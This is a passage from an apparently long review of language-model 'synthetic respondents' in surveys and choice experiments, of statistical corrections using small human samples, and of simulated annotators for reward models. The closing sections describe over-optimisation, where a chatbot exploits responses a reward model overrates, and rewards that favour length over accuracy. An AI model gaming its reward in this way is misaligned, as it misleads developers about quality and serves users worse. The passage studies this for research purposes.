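|---|---|---|
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
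| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, after correcting the distribution of answers to each question | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, a method that draws each answer separately and so could easily create a person who prays daily but doesn't believe in God. Much of the problem was that the models got the distribution of answers to individual questions wrong. When this was corrected (last row), the models did better than independent draws, so they evidently capture something about which opinions go together. The comparison also favours the statistical methods, because those methods used the real answers of the people they were tested on.

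The six models were mostly small, and the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum. They also tested three changes: using GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing more reasoning, and including all of a synthetic respondent's earlier answers. These changes brought some models close to independent draws or below them, but none did as well as the copula.

Models with similar scores can fail in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated respondents clustered around typical profiles, so less typical real people had no match among them. On the election survey, some of Qwen3.5 9B's simulated respondents combined answers in ways unlike any real person. Comparing average correlations between questions can miss these problems. On one such measure, drawing each answer independently scored about as well as a second sample of real people, probably because most questions in a broad survey are only weakly related.

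In Suchecki and Florès's study, the models linked opinions too closely. The researchers calculated how many independent dimensions the answers to the 15 questions effectively had. The number would be 15 if all the answers were unrelated, and 1 if each answer could be predicted perfectly from any other. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. This corresponds to a typical correlation between the answers to two questions of about 0.2 for people and nearly 0.4 for the models. Noise in the human answers probably accounts for some of the difference, because it weakens correlations.

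### Rare groups and the order of facts

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, found that synthetic respondents are least reliable for groups that are hard to recruit, though companies often promote them as a way to study such groups. The researchers tested 18 models, from very small ones to the large commercial systems, on policy questions from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans.

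On every issue, the models relied heavily on the person's party and used other facts about the person much less accurately. They were also much less accurate for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans. A model that relies mainly on party will give Black Republicans much the same opinions as other Republicans, even where their views differ. Lam and colleagues cite a similar finding from Singapore, where simulations were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

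Reordering the facts in the prompt without changing their wording changed estimates of overall opinion by ten percentage points or more. If researchers use the same order for every persona, part of this error may cancel out when they compare groups. But they need human answers to tell which order gives the right overall estimate.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had already found that small changes in wording affected the distribution of answers. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over three months. A company that tracks opinion with synthetic respondents could therefore mistake a change in the model for a change in the public.

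### Tests that found differences too small

The polling company Verasight found the opposite error, in which differences between political parties were too small. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when synthetic surveys fail. Still, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) set out to build the best synthetic poll they could.

The study started with 1,000 adult citizens from census records. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews then filled in each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 received each profile and estimated the probability of every possible answer to 16 questions, instead of choosing one answer to each.

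The average error was 6.6 percentage points. It was only 1.8 points for voting intentions for Congress and 2.1 points for approval of President Trump, about the same as the error from repeating a human poll of 1,000 people. For a question about awareness of recent events in Venezuela, the error was 12.8 points. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 synthetic people reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Asking the model to reason step by step about the profile reduced it from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

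The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated answers for each party's supporters were too close to an even split, and the errors for the two parties partly cancelled out in the total. The sample with 60% and 50% support in the earlier example shows the same pattern.

The method may have caused this. Separate statistical models filled in party, ideology and past vote, so the sample may have contained too many Democrats with conservative views or a history of voting for Trump. Asking for probabilities may also have made the results less extreme. If GPT-5.4 gives every Democrat an 80% chance of disapproving of a policy when the true share is 95%, Democrats as a group will look too divided. Asking for a single answer is more likely to produce the opposite error, because a model that always picks the more likely option would answer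 "disapprove" for every Democrat.

Verasight's first test is consistent with this. GPT-4o mini had to predict one answer per person, and on a question about housing rules it exaggerated support for both positions and almost never answered "don't know". *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), a report on that test, found overall errors of 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. *Synthetic Data vs Real Human Responses to Your Questions* (Morris and Leff, 2026) notes that the errors were larger for some groups and reached 30 points for the smallest.

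*Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared a language model's forecasts for the 2026 midterms with polling averages. Verasight created 1,000 personas in each of 14 states and had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how they would vote. It fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model could not have recalled the results, and compared them with the polling averages available then.

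| | Synthetic polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin (RMSE) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row is calculated from the first two. The real polls did slightly better, but 14 races are too few to measure the difference precisely. Some of the synthetic polls' accuracy came from the personas rather than from GPT-6-sol, because Verasight had calibrated the personas to the 2024 election.

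The synthetic voters mostly got the direction of the differences between demographic groups right. The differences correlated at 0.79 with those in a large poll of voters but were again too small. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, because the model can infer little from their party or past vote.

### Possible causes

Stereotypes in the training text could explain why models exaggerate some differences. People write more about what divides Republicans and Democrats than about what they agree on. The models' heavy reliance on party in Shor and colleagues' study fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A model may estimate the real differences accurately and exaggerate them only when told to act as a member of a group. Researchers could test this by asking the same model to estimate what share of Republicans support a policy. If its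 estimate is accurate but its synthetic Republicans are too extreme, the role-play is a more likely cause than the training text.

Another proposed cause is the training that makes chatbots give responses people prefer. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% another, a model trained only to maximise their approval will always give the first. Suchecki and Florès cite two studies from 2024 that make this plausible. One found that such training greatly reduces the variety of a model's output, and the other found that GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time to some survey questions. But Suchecki and Florès point out that neither study shows that this training caused the lack of variation in their own results. Comparing the same model before and after the training would be a better test. Ku and colleagues tried something similar by removing models' safety training, and got mixed results.

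Thin personas are a third possible cause. If a prompt contains only a few facts about a person, the model can't distinguish that person from others who share them. This can explain why answers vary too little within groups, but not why they vary too much between groups. In the European study, a simulator that always gave the average answer for a profile would have no variation within profiles and the correct 0.19 between them. The two models had 0.62 and 0.47 between profiles, so they must also have overweighted the facts they were given.

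Longer personas have not solved the problem. When Verasight added people's voting history and an opinion about tariffs, switched to a newer model and asked for reasoning, the results improved on some questions and got worse on others. Park and colleagues' interviews made digital twins more accurate, but the twins' answers still varied too little. Adding facts to a persona can help the model distinguish people, but the model can also rely on those facts too heavily.

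### From opinions to willingness to pay

A synthetic survey can exaggerate group differences in opinion without exaggerating differences in willingness to pay. Suppose two groups choose a product 70% and 40% of the time, and a model has the same preferences but weights four times as large. The logit formula then gives 97% and 16%, close to the exaggerated sample in the earlier example. The sales forecast for each group would be badly wrong, but willingness to pay would be correct because it is a ratio of weights. The errors found in opinion surveys are therefore better evidence of errors in choice shares than of errors in trade-offs.

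Overusing a single fact is more serious, because it can change the ratio itself. A model that exaggerates the effect of a low income will give price too much weight and undervalue every feature. The budget-conscious student in the hotel study shows this error. However, GPT-4o responded too weakly to drivers' wages, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly erased the differences between laptop buyers. Opinion surveys therefore give good reason to distrust synthetic differences in willingness to pay, but a company can't tell from them whether to adjust those differences up or down.

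Too little variation within groups can also hide demand for a premium version, as with the two populations of lunch box buyers. If a model links preferences too closely, people who want one feature will seem to want all the others, which matters when a company decides what to bundle.

Some evidence comes from surveys of economic preferences, which are closer to willingness to pay than political opinions are. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study that compared language models with 67,201 people in 74 countries who had taken part in the Global Preference Survey, which measures traits such as patience and willingness to take risks. The models reproduced most of the differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions, and they matched individuals only modestly.

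Errors may also be larger for consumer questions than for political ones. In *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Morris and Leff simulated Americans' answers about coffee and found an average error of 19.8 points. The model greatly overestimated heavy coffee drinking and purchases of well-known brands, much as GPT-4o did with soft drinks. In another Verasight test, of 52 questions on subjects such as health, education and technology, the average error was 14.5 points. The methods differed, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 6.6 points for political questions. Larger errors for consumer questions are plausible, though, because models are trained on thousands of polls about presidents and elections, while a new product has no polls to learn from. The coffee survey measured awareness, use and demand rather than trade-offs, so a model that overstates how much coffee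 people drink could still correctly estimate how much more they would pay for organic beans.

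## Correcting synthetic choices with a small human sample

A researcher can correct synthetic answers by putting some of the same questions to people, measuring the model's error on those questions, and removing that error from the rest. Survey statisticians have combined samples with predictions in this way since at least the 1970s. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general version for machine learning, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The method works for any label that a model produces in place of a person, including preference labels.

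### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose a company wants to know how often people would choose option A across a large set of tasks. A model answers 10,000 of them and chooses A in 70%. The company then draws another 200 tasks at random and gives them to both people and the model. On these, the model chooses A 72% of the time and people choose it 60% of the time. The model overestimates by 12 percentage points on this sample, so the company subtracts 12 points from the original 70% to get a corrected estimate of 58%.

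Pooling all the answers would give 69.8%, because the synthetic ones outnumber the human ones 50 to 1. Collecting more synthetic answers would only bring the result closer to 70%.

The same correction can be written as 60% + (70% − 72%) = 58%, which shows more clearly what the synthetic answers add. The human answers alone already give an unbiased estimate of 60%. The model chose A in 72% of the 200 tasks but 70% of the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 happened to favour A, so the correction subtracts 2 points. The synthetic answers therefore help only by reducing the random error that comes from sampling only 200 tasks, and they do that well only if the model and people tend to favour A in the same tasks.

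Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the variance of the corrected estimate:

variance = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

Y is a person's answer (1 for A and 0 for B), f is the model's answer to the same task, N is 10,000 and n is 200. The first term is tiny because N is large. An estimate from the human answers alone has a variance of Var(Y) / n, so the correction improves precision only if the model's errors vary less from task to task than the human answers do. The model's average error doesn't matter, because the correction removes it.

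If the model's choices are unrelated to people's, subtracting them only adds noise. A refined version called PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ, usually between 0 and 1:

corrected share = 60% + λ × (70% − 72%)

The best λ is close to 0 for a useless model. With the best λ and a very large N, the human sample is as informative as one of this size:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

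ρ is the correlation between human and synthetic answers across tasks. The table shows how many human tasks would be needed on their own to match the precision of the 200 tasks with a correction, assuming the tasks are independent.

| Tasks where the model and the person agree | Plain correction | Correction with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (unrelated choices) | 108 | 200 |
| 66% | 146 | 215 |
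| 75% | 200 | 255 |
| 80% | 253 | 299 |
| 88% (the most possible here) | 437 | 467 |

The plain correction makes the estimate less precise unless the model agrees with people at least 75% of the time. That is about how often people give the same answer when they repeat a choice.

### How much precision real surveys gain

Abdel Haq and colleagues' life-story survey shows how small the maximum gain can be. GPT-5.4's answers correlated with people's at 0.36, which would make a human sample as informative as one about 15% larger. The answers of two people who saw the same pair of stories correlated at 0.217, so a model that predicted the exact share of people choosing each story, but used no information about the individual, could explain at most 21.7% of the variance, for a gain of 28%. Even a model that predicted every respondent's true preference would not quite double the effective sample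 size, because people's answers are noisy.

Wei and Zhu measured the gains on 83 questions, 37 from the General Social Survey and 46 from a national health survey. Their large dataset was the American Community Survey, which records the demographics of more than three million people but not their answers to these questions. The best language model results helped as much as adding 2.8% more respondents for the average opinion question and 2.6% more for health questions. Conventional models trained on earlier waves of the surveys did better, at 7.5% and 12.2%. Gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women after adjusting for age and education.

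These models all received only demographic facts, which helps explain the small gains. Language models were more competitive on questions with few past answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers.

### Learning how people's choices differ from the model's

A choice experiment needs estimates of several weights, and the model may be wrong about each in a different way. *Large Language Models for Market Research*, by Wang, Zhang and Zhang, handles this in two steps. The first uses the tasks that both people and the model answered to estimate the probability of each human choice, given the attributes and the model's choice. The second applies these probabilities to a large set of tasks that only the model answered, and fits the usual logit formula to them. It looks for the weights that maximise

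sum over all tasks and options of g × log(P)

where g is the probability from the first step that a person would choose the option, and P is the probability that the logit formula gives it.

For example, in the earlier table's row with 66% agreement, people chose A in 68% of the tasks where the model chose A, and in 39% of those where it chose B. A synthetic choice of A therefore counts as 0.68 of a choice for A and 0.32 of a choice for B. The model chose A in 70% of the 10,000 tasks, so the corrected share for A is 0.70 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.39, or about 59%. The real method also takes the attributes into account, so it can detect when the model gives too much weight to one feature and too little to another.

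Wang, Zhang and Zhang first tested the method on a July 2020 survey about COVID-19 vaccines. The 1,971 American respondents each saw five pairs of vaccines that differed in efficacy, side effects, country of origin, endorsement and other attributes. The researchers treated the weights estimated from the full survey as the true weights. They then drew between 50 and 200 human choices, added 1,000 synthetic ones, and repeated this 50 times.

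With 100 human choices, pooling them with GPT-4o's answers raised the average percentage error in the weights by 17 points, while the two-step method lowered it by 8 points. Having GPT-4o compare the vaccines attribute by attribute before choosing made the pooled estimate even less accurate.

The second test used a survey in which 200 people each chose ten times among three sports cars. Pooling 100 human choices with GPT-4o's answers raised the error by 263 points, while the two-step method lowered it by 9.

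The table shows the savings with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 50 human examples. A saving of 50% means that reaching the same accuracy with human data alone would take twice as many human choices. The equivalent numbers of choices are calculated from the reported savings.

| Human choices used | Vaccines: saving | Vaccines: equivalent choices | Sports cars: saving | Sports cars: equivalent choices |
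|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.8% | 248 | 50.3% | 101 |
| 100 | 58.0% | 238 | 27.0% | 137 |
| 150 | 50.2% | 301 | 18.3% | 184 |
| 200 | 24.9% | 266 | 5.6% | 212 |

The best-known result, a saving of 24.9% to 79.8%, comes from the vaccine survey. The savings are modest in absolute terms. Each person in that survey made five choices, so the method reduced the number of people needed by about 13 to 40. In the car survey, where each person made ten choices, it reduced the number by one to five, and the saving at 200 choices was not statistically significant. OpenAI helped fund the research, according to the version published in *Marketing Science*.

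### Where the savings come from

Savings of 80% look surprising next to the small gains in the previous examples. This may be partly because 50 choices are far too few to estimate 11 weights. The standard method then produces extreme estimates, and anything that pulls them towards moderate values will reduce the error, even if it adds no information about people.

The results fit this explanation. With 50 human choices, the saving in the vaccine survey was between 72% and 80% for every model and prompt, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the fine-tuned GPT-4o. If the saving came from the content of the synthetic answers, better answers should have saved more. The corrected estimates were also about as good as estimates from 240 to 300 human choices, whether the researchers started with 50 or 200. A simple check would be to replace the model's answers with random ones and see how much of the saving remains.

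The two-step method also has a weaker guarantee than prediction-powered inference, because it assumes that the first step correctly describes how human choices relate to synthetic ones. Nobody can verify this assumption directly. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need it, because it uses the human sample to measure whatever error remains.

*Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three of the same authors, combines the two ideas. It uses the model's output as an additional predictor of a person's choice, then corrects the remaining error with the human sample. The output can be the model's choice or an embedding of its written reasoning. If researchers select the human sample at random, this method should never do worse in large samples than using the human data alone.

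They tested it on the same vaccine survey, where GPT-4o's choices matched people's only 54% of the time. The table shows the average percentage error in the weights.

| Method | 50 human choices | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 32.0 | 25.3 | 19.0 |
| Pooling | 48.5 | 45.8 | 40.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Unstable | 44.6 | 29.2 |
| The same with a tuned λ | Unstable | 29.7 | 21.0 |
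| New method, using embeddings | 16.5 | 17.2 | 16.2 |

Prediction-powered inference did worse than human data alone, as the formula predicts for a model that barely beats a coin flip. The new method did much better, but quadrupling the human data hardly changed its error, and with 100 or more human choices, its confidence intervals were about as wide as those from human data alone. Both findings suggest that much of the improvement again came from restraining extreme estimates, which the researchers did deliberately in the prediction step. The main comparison does not include a human-only method with similar restraint, although market researchers have long used such methods.

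Digital twins add information about each individual to the correction. Lu and colleagues used the twins from *Twin-2K-500* to estimate how price affects purchases of a household cleaning product. The twins bought it 30% of the time and people bought it 44% of the time, and their choices matched in 67% of cases. The new method with 100 human answers was as accurate as 300 human answers without the twins. The same twins barely improved prediction-powered inference with a tuned λ.

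### Delivery options and a regional experiment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Amazon, applied the two-step approach to far more data in *Agentic Economic Modeling*. They used a choice experiment with millions of observations, in which customers chose among four online stores with different delivery options and one physical store. For one randomly selected product, the researchers kept 10% of the customers' answers and replaced the rest with choices by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then used logistic regression to learn how the human choices related to Claude's.

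| Data used to estimate the weights | Change in error compared with the 10% human sample |
|---|---|
| Claude's choices only | +0.1 points |
| Human sample pooled with Claude's choices | −8.4 points |
| Claude's choices after correction | −16.6 points |
| Choices by a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B after correction | −16.5 points |

Claude's uncorrected choices were about as accurate as the human sample, a much better starting point than in the vaccine survey. Simple pooling achieved half of the improvement. Qwen, fine-tuned on surveys about 1,300 other products, did no better than Claude. The results cover only one product. They also give only changes in error, so it is unclear whether the correction removed most of the error or a small part of it.

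The second test simulated a real experiment in which a retailer added new features to its fast delivery options in some parts of the United States. The share of orders with same-day delivery fell by 0.6 percentage points. The researchers had only total shares for each of 906 postal areas, so they could not compare individual choices. They created more than 17,000 personas, had a language model choose delivery options for sampled orders, and gave each combination of persona and order a weight. They chose the weights so that the simulated shares matched the real ones in 10% of the areas, then used those weights to predict the effect in the other areas.

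| Source of the estimate | Change in the same-day share (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Real experiment, all areas | −60 ± 8 |
| Real experiment, 10% of areas | −57 ± 27 |
| Weighted personas, other 90% of areas | −65 ± 10 |
| Alternative correction, other 90% of areas | −39 ± 9 |

The uncorrected model correctly predicted a fall but apparently put it at about 350 basis points, so the correction removed a very large error. Putting the real delivery shares in the prompt did not work, because the model then too often picked the option that accounted for 97% of choices.

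The real experiment in 10% of the areas also gave nearly the right answer alone, with an estimate of −57. The personas' advantage is a narrower interval, which is hard to trust because the alternative correction's interval was equally narrow and did not contain the true effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals leave out the error from choosing the wrong correction model. Both −65 and −39 lie within the interval from the small human sample, so a company with only that sample could not have told which correction was right.

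*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) also weights synthetic respondents to match human totals, but for opinion surveys. The method generates a varied pool of synthetic respondents, uses known human results on some questions to choose and weight a small number of them, and predicts the results on other questions. Across 14 American surveys, the mean squared error was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points, so matching the totals on one set of questions evidently leaves considerable errors on others. The method cost around $0.80 per survey.

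### What the human sample has to cover

A correction removes only the errors that the human sample reveals. Suppose a model overstates the appeal of option A by 12 points among people under 65 and understates it by 5 points among older people. If the human sample contains nobody over 65, the correction subtracts 12 points for everyone and leaves the estimate for older people 17 points too low. Lu and colleagues extend their method to samples that underrepresent some groups by weighting people from those groups more heavily, but the sample must include some people from each group.

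Estimating choices for small groups is almost as difficult. If 20 of the 200 human tasks come from one group, the standard error of that group's choice share is about 11 percentage points without a correction, and synthetic answers can reduce it only modestly. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections based on very small samples can be unstable and that the usual confidence intervals become unreliable. They also note that the method does not fix an unrepresentative human sample. If the human answers come from an online panel, the corrected estimate describes the kind of people who join online panels.

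The error measured on one product may not apply to a new one. Fine-tuning on laptop choices made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at estimating how much people value tablet features, and a correction learned from laptops could fail in the same way. A company can use an old correction as a first guess, but it needs new human answers to check it.

Errors also change over time. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the result of the whole delivery experiment from its early data. The first day of human data gave an effect of −17 basis points, and the correction moved it only to −24. With a week of data, the corrected estimates were −38 and −41, still well short of the full experiment's −60. The share of same-day orders fluctuated by up to 40% during the experiment, and the model could not learn from the early data how customers would behave later.

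### Spending the money on more people

No single minimum size for the human sample applies to every study, as *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) also concludes. The size needed depends on the precision required and on the correlation between human and synthetic answers. Estimating a share near 50% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,070 independent human answers. With a correlation of 0.36, a well-tuned correction reduces that to about 930. With a correlation of 0.70, the highest that noise would have allowed in the life-story survey, the estimate still takes about 545.

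A researcher can estimate the correlation between human and synthetic answers from the first hundred or so human answers, then decide whether to continue with synthetic ones. If the survey has several questions, the correlation will probably differ between them, and the researcher can assign more people to the questions where the model does badly. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) develops a method for planning this allocation before the survey starts. The researcher can also fine-tune the model on human answers, and *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) studies how to combine fine-tuning with correction. The researcher should not measure the error on the same answers that trained the model, because the model will fit those unusually well.

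For an ordinary consumer survey, the financial case for correction is weak. Lu and colleagues put the cost of a choice experiment at $5 to $20 per respondent. If a correction makes a sample of 300 people as informative as one of 345, it saves the cost of 45 respondents, or $225 to $900. Brand and colleagues' synthetic surveys cost between $3 and about $500 to run, before counting the researchers' time. Wang, Zhang and Zhang reach a more favourable conclusion partly because they assume $50 per person and no cost for the model. The case is stronger for respondents who are expensive or hard to find, such as surgeons or buyers of industrial machinery, if the model's answers track theirs.

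The series of choices made by each additional human respondent also helps show how preferences differ within the population. A corrected average doesn't contain this information, no matter how many synthetic answers went into it.

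## Simulated preferences as training data for reward models

Developers train chatbots partly on preference labels. Each label records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator preferred. The annotator can be a person or a language model standing in for one, called a simulated annotator. A reward model learns from the labels to score new responses, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. Errors in the labels can change the chatbot's behaviour before anyone notices them, because thousands of labels go into training without producing a number that would look wrong. A company that surveys synthetic respondents, by contrast, can see an absurd willingness to pay and discard it.

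### From preference labels to rewards

Choosing between two responses is a choice-experiment task in which the options are texts. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It is the logit formula with the rewards, or scores, of the two responses (r_A and r_B) in place of their utilities.

A reward model is a language model that outputs a score instead of text, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It can therefore learn to reward any feature of a response that predicts those choices, including features nobody meant to reward.

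Turning the formula around gives the reward gap that a particular split of opinion produces:

r_A − r_B = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B)

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes the usual next step. The developer looks for a chatbot that earns high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty, called the KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the responses have changed, and a weight β sets its strength. The best chatbot under this objective has the following odds of producing A rather than B:

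odds after training = odds before training × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Replacing human annotators with simulated ones changes only the labels in a reward model's training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the human choice probability with an AI model's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) counts any difference between the two probabilities as bias. This definition covers both a simulator that overestimates how often people choose the more popular response and one that picks the less popular response, although these errors affect training differently.

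### Errors in scale, trade-offs and representation

Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. The reward gap is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. If a simulator picks A 95% of the time, the gap is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. Both reward models score A higher. But if the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.5, a chatbot trained with the human labels writes A 69% of the time (odds of about 2.25 to 1), while one trained with the simulated labels writes it 99.7% of the time (about 360 to 1).

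The scale of simulated preferences cancels out of willingness to pay, but it affects a reward model trained on those preferences. Even when a simulator's trade-offs are exactly right, the wrong scale can lead to a chatbot that almost never gives the response 40% of people prefer.

If the simulator exaggerates all gaps by the same factor, a developer can correct for this with a stronger penalty. In this example, raising β from 0.5 to 3.6 would bring the simulated result back to 69%, but the developer needs human labels to find that value. If the simulator exaggerates some gaps more than others, no single β works for every pair. For example, the simulator might be overconfident about matters of taste but nearly right about matters of fact, preferring the correct answer 97% of the time when people prefer it 95% of the time. With β at 3.6, the chatbot would then give the correct answer only 72%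 of the time, compared with 99.7% under human labels and the original β.

In the first example, overconfidence doesn't reduce average approval. A chatbot that always writes A pleases 60% of people, while one that writes A 69% of the time pleases about 54%. But people who prefer B get it less often. Training on human labels can harm them in the same way if the penalty is weak, since a β of 0.1 makes the chatbot write A 98% of the time even with the 60% split. Noise in human labels explains little of the gap between 60% and 95%. If people report the opposite of their real preference 15% of the time, as in the repeated political surveys, then about 64% truly prefer A when 60% say they do.

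Wrong trade-offs in simulated preferences can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose that, for people, a factual error lowers the reward by 1.0 and each extra 100 words raises it by 0.1. Response A has no errors, and B has one error and 300 more words. A's advantage is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so 67% of people choose it. If the simulator's choices instead imply a reward of 0.4 per 100 words, A's advantage becomes 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the reward model scores the longer, inaccurate response higher. No choice of β can correct this, and a weaker penalty only makes the chatbot write B more often.

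Leaving a minority out of the simulation can also reverse the ranking of two responses, especially where most people have no strong view. Suppose 80% of users split 52% to 48% in favour of response A, while the other 20% choose A only 5% of the time. Overall, A is chosen 43% of the time. A simulator that reproduces only the larger group chooses A 52% of the time, so a reward model trained on its choices would tend to score A higher, even though most users choose the other response.

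| Simulator's error | Prefer A: people | Prefer A: simulator | Chatbot writes A: human labels | Chatbot writes A: simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 60% | 95% | 69% | 99.7% |
| Trade-off between length and accuracy | 67% | 45% | 80% | 40% |
| Missing minority | 43% | 52% | 36% | 54% |

All of the chatbot figures are calculated from the formulas, assuming an even start and a β of 0.5. They show what effect such errors would have, but finding out how often real simulators make them requires experiments.

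### Rewards that keep the disagreement

A single reward model trained on everyone's labels loses information about minorities, even when the labels are accurate. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that using one Bradley-Terry score per response merges disagreement into the majority's signal, which training then amplifies. They propose using several weighted reward models. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer trains one chatbot on each reward model and can then offer users several answers, let them pick a chatbot, or choose one at random according to the weights.

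If each reward model copied one randomly chosen annotator, a set of 25 would be enough to keep the typical error within 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues have to find such a set without knowing which annotator gave which label, and they prove that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP). Their practical method adds one reward model at a time to correct the remaining error. In their tests, the resulting sets matched annotators' disagreement more closely than the best possible single reward model with a fixed ranking. But the method needs the true split of opinion on each pair. If a simulator gives 95% where people are split 60 to 40, the set will reproduce the wrong split.

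*Judging with Confidence* (2025) addresses the simulator's overconfidence by training it to state what share of annotators would prefer each response. One of its methods penalizes the simulator by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the label (1 or 0). One label per pair of responses is enough, because stating the true share gives the lowest average penalty. When 60% of annotators prefer A, a simulator that states 60% has an average penalty of 0.24, and one that states 95% has an average penalty of 0.36. With the same total number of labels, training on one label for each of 50,000 prompts worked better than training a simulator to copy the proportions from ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts. The method reduces the overconfidence but leaves much of it. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the mean squared error was 0.076, a typical error of about 28 percentage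 points.

### How AlpacaFarm simulated disagreement

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AlpacaFarm* that a simulator with too little disagreement can mislead researchers even when its individual labels look good. They built a simulator so that researchers could compare training methods without paying annotators. They collected preferences on 10,000 instructions from crowdworkers and from language models, trained versions of LLaMA 7B on each set, and had people judge the results.

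A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, roughly as often as another crowdworker did, but training on its labels gave different results. With human labels, harder optimisation improved the chatbot up to a point, after which the reward kept rising while people liked the responses less. This effect, called over-optimisation, happens because the chatbot finds responses that the reward model overrates. When GPT-4 both provided the labels and judged the results, the chatbot seemed to keep improving, so a researcher would have concluded that much harder optimisation was safe. Drawing 1,024 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward also appeared to be the best method, whereas people preferred the results of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

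Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. They found that a single label differed from the majority of three others at a rate of 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4. They therefore created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random. This raised the rate to 0.43, somewhat above the human level, and over-optimisation appeared.

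The flips have their effect partly by shrinking the gaps between rewards. If 95% of the original labels favour A, only 72.5% do after flipping, and the reward gap falls from 2.94 to 0.97. Over-optimisation was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the flips, but it also seemed to occur with flips alone. The experiment therefore shows that noise matters, but it is weaker evidence about real differences in taste. Random flips carry no information about what a minority wants, because they are equally likely on every pair.

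The final simulator ranked training methods and existing models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 when counting only those trained separately on human and simulated labels. The simulator is therefore useful for research, but it was a poor source of labels for training a finished chatbot. The table shows how often people preferred each model's responses to those of text-davinci-003.

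| Model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| PPO with human labels | 55% |
| PPO with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO with labels from the 13 annotators and random flips | 43% |

The most realistic simulator produced no improvement, while the unrealistically consistent one produced about half the improvement that human labels did. Researchers need the noise in simulated labels to predict the results of training on human labels, but developers who only want a good chatbot are better off without it.

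Human labels still gave the best result, although they were much noisier than GPT-4's. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias and AI feedback as the reverse, which fits this result. Training can average out random errors over thousands of labels, but a consistent preference for the wrong feature remains. However, the 5-point difference is only about two standard errors, and the same small pool of crowdworkers both provided the human labels and judged the results. Dubois and colleagues had also chosen crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test labels, which probably removed some genuine disagreement.

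Training clearly rewarded length, among other features. Responses averaged 278 characters before training and 570 when the researchers kept the best of 16. But crowdworkers also preferred longer responses, so this isn't evidence of an error in the simulator. A developer who considers length a distraction would have to correct for it in human labels too.

### Google's simulator and the case for simulation

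In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a newer simulator, built from human feedback instead of a prompt, to find out how many labels a chatbot needs. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences scored both responses in each pair. They converted the two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and drew the choice at random according to that probability. If the probability of A is 60%, the simulator picks A in about 60% of repetitions, so it has the kind of randomness that AlpacaFarm had to add by hand.

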